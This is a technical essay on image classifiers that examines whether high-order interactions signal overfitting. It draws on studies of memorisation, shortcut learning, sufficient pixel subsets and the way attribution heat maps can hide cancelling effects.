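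On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation value of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image considerably improved accuracy on a particular test image. These pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended on only one training image.

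They then trained networks on CIFAR-100 without the helpful training pictures from these pairs.

| Accuracy on | All training pictures | Without the helpful ones |
|---|---|---|
| the whole test set | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| the 888 affected test pictures | 72.1% | 45.4% |

Almost all of the loss came from the affected pictures. Each memorised picture had therefore helped with a few similar pictures and hardly at all with the rest, as the theory predicts.

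Part of this benefit comes from how the data was collected. The strongest links almost always join near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are common in CIFAR-100, although more than 80% of the links are weaker than these. The benefit was also measured against removing random pictures, and the result depends on which pictures are used for comparison. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) reports that on ImageNet, removing the least memorised pictures lowered accuracy more than removing the most memorised ones. A classifier's ability therefore still comes mainly from typical pictures.

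Memorisation can also do harm. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorisation may lower performance when many labels are wrong, and that how far the theory applies to typical datasets is unclear. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes harm on a dataset of water and land birds in which most birds appear against their usual background. A network can classify most of these pictures by the background and memorise the exceptions, which leaves little training signal for learning what the birds look like.

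### How the tests would class a useful exception

The interactions that a network learns for a rare picture would often fail the reference-network test, even if they helped with every new picture of that kind. In the example with 5,000 rare kinds, a test set of 10,000 pictures has only an 18% chance of containing a given kind. If it doesn't, a reference network trained on the test set has no similar picture to learn from and will probably lack the interaction. Training several reference networks on the same test set does not solve this, because the picture is missing for all of them. The Jaccard test has a similar weakness, since an effect that matters on one picture in 50,000 almost disappears from an average over a whole class.

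An interaction's order would not separate useful exceptions from useless ones either, because an exception for an unusual bee needs as many patches as one for a mislabelled bee. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, states that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare groups. Even if interactions learned for a few hard pictures are noise on most others, as Cheng and colleagues assume, they could still help classify the few new pictures that resemble the hard ones.

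Researchers could check this with the pairs from CIFAR-100, for which Feldman and Zhang have published their estimates. They would train networks with and without the memorised picture, then look for interactions on the paired test picture that appear only in networks trained on the memorised one. If many of these interactions were high-order and raised the score of the true class, memorisation would have produced high-order interactions that improve predictions.

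Feldman and Zhang also found that networks of different designs largely memorised the same pictures, whereas the confusing samples that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues identified usually changed with a network's lower layers. Both results can be right, because Feldman and Zhang averaged over thousands of training runs, which hides differences between single networks. It remains uncertain, however, whether confusing samples are memorised pictures.

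The long-tail argument also suggests that pruning could do harm that doesn't show in overall accuracy. Li and colleagues removed most of the high-order strength from two networks without lowering their overall accuracy. Feldman and Zhang warn that compressing a model may limit its ability to memorise, which hurts rare groups most. A loss of ten percentage points on groups that make up 2% of the test set would lower overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. Measuring accuracy on the rare pictures would show whether the removed interactions were redundant.

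### A tendency in natural data

Defenders of the claim can reply that they study photographs and sentences, in which most useful patterns involve a few parts, and never meant the claim to cover parity. Parity also breaks a condition of their sparsity theorem, because the average output on masked strings alternates between 1 and 0 as more 1s are revealed. Abbe and colleagues found that networks learn the full parity only from unusual starting weights, so an ordinary network with many high-order interactions is unlikely to have learned such a rule.

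Evidence from outside the group supports this reply for images. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used an algorithm to search for activation functions, which each unit of a network applies to its input and which influence how complex the learned functions tend to be. For image classification, the best ones it found were nearly identical to the standard ones, which favour simple functions. Activation functions that favour more complexity did better on tables of data, regression, tasks prone to shortcuts and tasks that show grokking. However, *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that the role of simplicity differs between types of image task. One reason to expect such differences is that the high-order networks relied more on the overall structure of a picture.

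Joint effects in large contexts are also normal in image classifiers. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* reports that pairs of patches interact strongly when very few or nearly all of the other patches are visible, and weakly in between. This pattern was present by the tenth epoch and stayed stable through the end of training, in networks for images, text, three-dimensional shapes and tables. The finding is about pairs in context, not AND effects of many patches, but it shows that one common form of complexity does not come from overfitting late in training.

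These counterexamples don't refute the claim that high-order interactions indicate overfitting on average in natural images and text, but that claim isn't enough to diagnose a single network. Inferring overfitting from high-order interactions requires assuming that the useful patterns in the task are simple. This depends on the data, so measuring the network cannot establish it. Even if the assumption holds for most pictures, the high-order strength in one classifier may combine memorised errors, memorised rare cases that help, and harmless noise. To tell these apart, a researcher has to remove the interactions and test how predictions change on new pictures, including rare ones.

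## What studies of image regions show

The order of an interaction is the number of patches involved, regardless of where they are in the image. A network that recognises leopards by one patch of fur and a network that recognises them by one patch of picture frame both use an interaction of order 1. Telling them apart requires checking which regions of the image each network uses.

A network can rely on the wrong region for two reasons. The region may predict the label throughout the dataset, for example because every photograph of one animal comes from the same park, or it may predict the label only in the training set, by chance. Suppose half of all pictures have a bright lower left corner, regardless of what they show. The chance that at least 22 of 30 training pictures of leopards have one is 0.8%. Among 1,000 such independent features, about eight would seem to predict leopards in the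 training set but would not help classify new pictures.

In the strict sense, a network overfits only if it uses such accidental features. Recognising the park is instead a learned shortcut, which a test set from the same source can't reveal.

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, distinguish overfitting from shortcut learning by how a network uses irrelevant features. An overfitted network uses them in addition to relevant ones, while a network that has learned a shortcut uses them instead. This difference affects which pictures expose the fault. Suppose the background adds 4 to the log-odds of the true class in both networks, while the object adds 3 in the overfitted network and only 0.5 in the shortcut network. Without the background, the true class has a probability of 95% in the overfitted network and 62% in the shortcut network. A misleading background that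 subtracts 4 would make both networks wrong.

How a network uses a feature is separate from why the feature predicts the label. A network can memorise a mislabelled leopard by an accidental detail of its fur, even though the fur is in the relevant region. It can also use a park that appears throughout the dataset, as well as the animal. Müller and Klausing's distinction describes a common tendency, but it can't replace checking whether the feature predicts the label in new pictures.

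*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) formally defines a shortcut by comparing two features. One is a shortcut relative to the other if the model wrongly relies on it more, judged by the model's performance on conflicting samples. If the features are an object and a background, conflicting samples would be pictures in which the two indicate different classes.

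### Pictures with 95% of their pixels missing

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020; published at NeurIPS 2021) asked how little of a picture a classifier needs. They call a set of pixels sufficient if the network still gives its original answer with a chosen confidence, such as 99%, when every other pixel is set to the average value. To find a small sufficient set, they repeatedly mask the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least, and keep the pixels that remain at the end. This would take too long on larger pictures, so there they rank the pixels by the gradient of the confidence and mask many at each step.

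On CIFAR-10, networks needed on average less than 5% of an image, or about 50 of its 1,024 pixels, to reach 99% confidence. Four people shown only the 5% of pixels that mattered most to a network named the right class 19% of the time, compared with about 94% for people shown whole images. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a network treats a region as strong evidence for a class even though the region contains no meaningful feature.

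They then trained new networks on the chosen pixels alone. The table gives the results for one design, ResNet18.

| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| whole | whole | 95.2% |
| whole | chosen 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| whole | random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| chosen 5% of pixels | chosen 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| random 5% of pixels | random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

A pattern found only in the training sample would not have helped classify the test images. Carter and colleagues therefore call these patterns statistically valid and distinguish overinterpretation from overfitting, which lowers test accuracy.

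The researchers found the same on ImageNet. An Inception v3 network needed on average only about 9% of an image's pixels to be 90% confident, and these pixels lay mostly along the borders. In a picture of a pizza, they were on the plate and the table. An Inception v3 network trained on a selected 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy on the corresponding test pixels, compared with 77.5% for the original network on whole images. The researchers conclude that border pixels are enough for both training and testing.

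That conclusion has a weakness, because the first network also chose the pixels in the test pictures after seeing each whole picture, and its choices can reveal the class. If it tended to keep pixels at the top for aeroplanes and at the bottom for frogs, a second network could identify the class from the positions alone. Choosing 51 of 1,024 positions can convey about 290 bits of information, and identifying one of ten classes takes fewer than four. *Seeing Why* reports this problem in a similar retraining test, where the pattern of deleted pixels alone revealed the class.

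Other networks trained on whole pictures reached an accuracy of only 26% to 29% on the pixels that one ResNet18 had chosen, although new networks of different designs could learn to use those pixels. Carter and colleagues infer that the data contain many different predictive patterns and that each network relies on its own. The result could also arise if the positions of the chosen pixels encoded the class and a new network had to learn that code. Keeping the same border in every picture would distinguish between these explanations, because the positions would then carry no information. Random positions can't encode the class, so the accuracy of 51% on random pixels shows that scattered pixels do contain information about the class.

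A small sufficient set of pixels can involve low-order or high-order interactions. When only 50 pixels are visible, the classifier's output equals its output on the fully masked image plus the sum of all effects within those 50 pixels. Those effects could be 50 separate effects of order 1 or a single effect of order 50.

The remedy that Carter and colleagues tested shows why the two measures can diverge. They randomly set 20% of the input pixels to zero during training and testing. This lowered ResNet18's test accuracy from 95.2% to 94.2% but raised its accuracy on corrupted pictures from 75.1% to 80.4%. The sufficient sets also became larger. An AND effect of eight pixels needs all eight to remain, which happens only 17% of the time under this dropout, so the training probably also weakened high-order effects. If so, the evidence spread over more pixels while fewer of them had to act together.

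### Newer image models

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, searched for small sufficient sets of pixels in 15 ImageNet models, some with over a billion parameters. Their method covers parts of the image in many combinations and scores each part by how often it helps preserve the original class. It then adds pixels in order of score until that class ranks first, with no minimum confidence required.

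The average set covered from 5% of the picture for one of the largest convolutional models to 25% for an Inception model. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the small sets of the larger models "may indicate overfitting", but their accuracy figures don't support this. The two families with especially small sets, ConvNext and EVA, classified 88% to 89% of the labelled pictures correctly, compared with 80% to 84% for the Inception models. Small sets can also come from a robust rule, since a network that recognises the sky from any one of ten blue patches needs only one of them. Kelly and colleagues also note that set size seems to indicate how well a model handles masked pictures.

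In all 15 models, misclassified images needed larger sets on average than correctly classified ones. Carter and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10. The two studies used different images, networks and search methods, and only Carter and colleagues required a fixed confidence, so neither large nor small sets can be treated as a general sign of an unsound answer.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) uses the boxes that people have drawn around objects in ImageNet to check whether the evidence lies on the object. A vision transformer turns each picture into 196 tokens, one per patch, and can work without some of them. Kang and colleagues remove one token at a time and record how far the probability of the true class falls, so they don't need to replace the patch with grey or an average colour.

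Two ratios compare the tokens outside the box with those inside it. One divides the average influence outside by the average inside, and the other divides the largest influence outside by the largest inside. The second is useful because averaging can hide the strong influence of a single token, such as one on a watermark. Suppose 116 tokens lie outside the box, and the watermark token has an influence of 0.3 while the rest have none. If the average influence inside the box is 0.01 and the largest is 0.02, the ratio of averages is only 0.26, but the ratio of the largest values is 15.

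Kang and colleagues found that the training method greatly affects how much a model relies on cues outside the object, even when the architecture is the same. In some ImageNet classes, several models relied on such cues for many of the pictures, and the causes included watermarks and background artefacts. Finding the same cue in several models suggests that it is a regularity of the dataset, but models trained on the same pictures could also have learned the same coincidence in the sample. Testing whether the cue predicts the class in held-out pictures would settle this.

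Models that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on a benchmark of 124 spurious patterns, and the models often relied on those patterns. Training on artificial examples improved their answers on patterns absent from that training, but somewhat reduced overall performance. This improvement seems unlikely if each failure came from a separate memorised coincidence.

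However, a drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds may have causes other than the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examines CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with text, by masking groups of related pixels. An earlier benchmark study had attributed CLIP's errors on animals mainly to the background, but the 2025 paper attributes them to unusual viewpoints, changes of scale and confusion between similar species.

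### The leopards' dark edge

The evidence maps in *Seeing Why* showed that a simulated quantum classifier recognised leopards by the dark top edge of the photographs. When Tongloy and Jomtarak overwrote the border, accuracy on leopards fell to 10%, and overall accuracy fell from 62% to 47%.

Leopards alone can't explain that overall drop. The test set had 300 pictures, 30 in each class, so a drop of 15 percentage points is about 45 more mistakes. At most 27 of these can be leopards, since three leopards were still classified correctly, so at least 18 or so must come from other classes. Either those classes also depended on the border, or overwriting it disturbed the rest of the picture. The second is possible because the classifier's encoding subtracts the picture's mean and rescales everything, so a change at the edge alters the values in the middle. Overwriting an equally large area elsewhere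 would show how much of the drop comes from overwriting itself.

The dark row was a property of the dataset. In the training pictures, the top row of the leopard photographs had a mean brightness of 54, compared with 168 in the other classes, and the border held a median 98% of the net evidence for leopards. The researchers could not have detected this from test accuracy. A classifier of the same design reached 62% with the shortcut and 63.7% after they trimmed the edges, and the margin of error with 300 pictures is more than five percentage points. They chose the trim after seeing maps of test pictures, so they treat their results on the trimmed data as exploratory.

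The maps can contain only effects of orders 1 and 2. They divide up the measured probability of a class, minus the share it would get without any information. When the total transmitted light is fixed, this difference is a sum of terms that each involve one encoded value or the product of two. The map gives each value its own term and half of every product that includes it. Even without higher-order effects, the shortcut was strong enough to determine how nearly every leopard image was classified.

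The classifier as a whole may still have high-order interactions, because its encoding mixes information from all pixels and a further non-linear step turns the measured probabilities into the final ones. Masking patches of the original photograph and applying the Shanghai group's formula could therefore give effects of any order.

### Networks take the easier of two patterns

Photographs rarely allow a fair comparison between two cues, because researchers don't control how hard each cue is to learn. In *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations*, Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) generated images that gave them this control. A cellular automaton fills an image row by row, using a fixed rule to set each pixel based on a few pixels in the row above. The networks had to distinguish these images from copies with shuffled pixels.

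The researchers measured a rule's difficulty by (1 + k) × ln n, where k is the number of neighbouring pixels the rule uses and n is the number of values a pixel can have. This is about 2.1 for two neighbours and two values, and about 37.6 for 20 neighbours and six values. Three common convolutional designs learned easy rules almost perfectly and failed on difficult ones, with a sharp transition in between.

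Lei and colleagues joined two patterns side by side, one easy and one hard, in proportions of 50:50 or 80:20. Either pattern alone was enough to give the right answer. The network's accuracy followed its accuracy on the easier pattern alone, regardless of that pattern's position or share of the picture. When both patterns were of medium difficulty, however, the network did worse than it would have with the easier one alone, especially if that pattern filled little of the picture.

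Lei and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning is an inherent trait of convolutional networks, which is a broad claim to base on three network designs and artificial images. Neither half of their images is more relevant than the other, so "shortcut" here means the easier pattern. The result still matters for interaction order because a rule with few inputs needs only a few pixels to act together. Picking the network with simpler interactions might therefore mean picking the one with the shortcut.

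### What each test would catch

A pattern can be simple or complex, and it can lie on the object or elsewhere. Each pattern in the table is assumed to predict the label throughout the dataset. The pictures in the shifted test set have the same objects but different incidental features.

| Pattern | Ordinary test set | Shifted test set | Measure of interaction order |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple, on the object | good result, correctly | good result, correctly | no warning, correctly |
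| complex, on the object | good result, correctly | good result, correctly | false alarm |
| simple, off the object | misses the shortcut | catches it | misses the shortcut |
| complex, off the object | misses the shortcut | catches it | gives a warning, but because of the order and not the region |

The leopards' dark edge and a corner marker that fits in one patch both belong in the third row. The second row includes a network that recognises a bird by the arrangement of six parts, which would cause a false alarm.

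If the pattern is instead an accident of the training sample, an ordinary test set can reveal it in all four cases, at least through a higher loss, provided the pattern affects enough test pictures. The order measure would detect only complex accidents. It would miss a simple one, such as the bright corner that happened to appear in 22 of 30 leopard pictures.

A shifted test set helps detect a shortcut only if it changes the cue that the network relies on. New leopard photographs with different scenery but the same dark frame would leave the shortcut in place. Removing a cue is also a weaker test than reversing it, as the example with log-odds of 3 and 4 shows. Adding a dark top row to pictures of aeroplanes and counting how many the network classifies as leopards would be a more demanding test than cropping the leopard pictures.

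*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes a method for detecting shortcuts when nobody has marked the spurious regions. It requires a suspected attribute, such as which hospital a scan came from, and a second network that predicts this attribute. If attribution maps rank the image regions in the same order of importance for both networks, the network under study may be using the attribute as a shortcut. Comparison with a baseline network helps account for regions that would be important to any network. The method depends on the attribution maps, which can miss large effects.

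### How a heat map can hide cancelling effects

A heat map gives each patch one number. According to the study of confusing samples by Zhang and colleagues, earlier research showed that fourteen methods for making such maps can be understood as ways of reallocating interactions. The Shapley value, for example, divides each AND effect equally among its patches and adds up each patch's shares. Removing one patch at a time gives each patch the full sum of the AND effects it belongs to. In both methods, positive and negative effects cancel, so the map shows only each patch's net effect.

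Suppose a network adds 4.6 to the log-odds for a patch G on a leopard's body. Four patches on the border, A, B, C and D, have these joint effects:

- A and B: +6
- B and C: −6
- C and D: +6
- D and A: −6

Each border patch belongs to one positive and one negative effect of the same size.

| Map | G | Each border patch |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 4.6 | 0 |
| Removing one patch at a time | 4.6 | 0 |
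| Sizes of the effects, ignoring their signs and shared equally | 4.6 | 6 |

The border accounts for 84% of the total strength, although the first two maps show a network that relies only on the leopard. The cancellation ratio is also 0.84. Hiding any single border patch changes nothing, because the two effects it removes cancel each other. Hiding A and D together leaves only the −6 effect between B and C, and the log-odds fall to −1.4.

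The same happens at higher orders. If two more border patches, E and F, belong to all four sets, every effect has order 4 and the first two maps still show zero for the whole border. Real effects will rarely cancel exactly, but a signed map will still understate a region to the extent that its effects cancel. This matters because the supposed sign of overfitting is a large number of cancelling effects.

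Removing one token from the intact picture removes every AND effect that contains it, whatever the order, so the measured change includes high-order effects, added together with their signs. Kang and colleagues describe this change as the first-order part of the Shapley value and say that interactions make up the rest, which is misleading in terms of AND effects. The measurement does not include OR effects of two or more tokens, because one visible token is enough to keep them. In the border example, both of Kang and colleagues' ratios would be zero. Influences can also cancel between tokens. If one token outside the box has an influence of +0.3 and another −0.3, the average outside is zero, although the ratio of the largest values would still reveal the problem.

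The leopard maps have the same limitation, because the 89% they assign to the border is a share of the net evidence. For instance, if the border contributed +8.9 and the rest of the picture contributed +20 and −18.9, the net would be 10 and the border's share would be 89%, even though the larger contributions came from elsewhere. Overwriting the border provides stronger evidence for the shortcut, because it changes the picture and measures the classifier's output directly.

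A map of pairs shows more than a map of single patches. In the example with four border patches, it would show all four effects. But *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* explains that the usual index for pairs combines the joint effect of two patches over contexts of every size. The index can therefore be close to zero when two patches support each other with little else visible but oppose each other with nearly everything visible.

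A negative joint effect between two features is also ambiguous, as *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out. It may mean that the features can replace each other or that one cancels the other's effect. Suppose an object patch and a background patch each raise the output by 1 alone, and both together also raise it by 1. Their joint effect is −1 because the background repeats the object's evidence. The joint effect is also −1 if the object patch alone raises the output by 1, the background patch alone does nothing, and both together do nothing. In that case, the background cancels the object's effect on the output.

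Maps also differ between methods and between trained networks. Lei and colleagues tested widely used methods on pictures where they knew which part mattered, and found that the methods varied greatly in how well they identified it. *Seeing Why* compared classifiers trained from different random starting points. Their maps agreed little pixel by pixel, but agreed better when the researchers summed the evidence over larger blocks. The total for a whole border is therefore more reliable than the value of any one pixel.

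Even an accurate explanation helps only if people object to what it reveals. Müller and Klausing showed 59 participants the decisions of a simulated classifier that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each decision came with five pictures that supposedly activated the classifier in a similar way. An instruction video had warned participants that these explanations could be too similar to the original picture. If all five had the same background as the original, the classifier was presumably using the background, which was irrelevant. Participants gave such classifiers an average rating of 55.0 out of 100, compared with 53.6 when the backgrounds varied, a difference that was not statistically significant.

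### Measuring cancellation and location together

None of these studies measures both how much the interaction effects cancel and whether they lie in the wrong region of the image. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately, so it is unclear whether networks that rely on backgrounds have more cancelling interactions than others.

The study of confusing samples can't show whether a network relied on the background. Zhang and colleagues cropped the birds in its photographs from their backgrounds, so cancelling effects in those pictures can't be evidence of such reliance. For the other pictures, they added up the positive and the negative interaction strengths separately at each order, which discards the positions of the patches.

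Carter and colleagues' results offer an indirect hint. ResNet18 was on average 1.6 percentage points more confident on the chosen 5% of pixels than on the whole picture. The effects involving any of the other pixels must therefore have added up to little or to a negative total, so they were either small or largely cancelled one another. However, the selection method favours this result because it tends to keep pixels with helpful effects and discard those with harmful ones, so it would find such a subset in many networks, whether or not they had overfitted.

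*H-Sets* (2026) presents a method that locates groups of more than two interacting pixels in image classifiers. It uses second derivatives of the output to find pairs, then merges strongly interacting pairs into larger sets. This assumes that if a large set interacts, all its subsets do too. Cancellation can break this rule. If a pair belongs to two larger sets with effects of +3 and −3, its second derivative can be zero on the intact picture. The method also uses an image segmentation model to favour merges within one region, which makes it less suited to finding interactions between an object and its background.

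Researchers could directly test whether cancelling high-order effects indicate overfitting or shortcuts by training the same network on three versions of a dataset: one unchanged, one with a small marker on most pictures of one class, and one with some wrong labels. They would then extract interactions from patches on the object and outside it, including the borders. If the effects indicate overfitting and not shortcuts, they should increase with the wrong labels and hardly at all with the marker.

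High-order effects would be hard to assign to regions because nearly all of them include both object and background. With five patches on the object and five outside it, 20 of the 45 possible pairs lie entirely in one region, but only 2 of the 252 possible sets of five do. Counting an effect as "wrong" because it contains a background patch would therefore automatically make high orders look bad. The researcher could instead treat the whole background as a single part. This would make the assignment clear, but it would also add together the effects within the background, so any that cancelled would disappear from the measurement.
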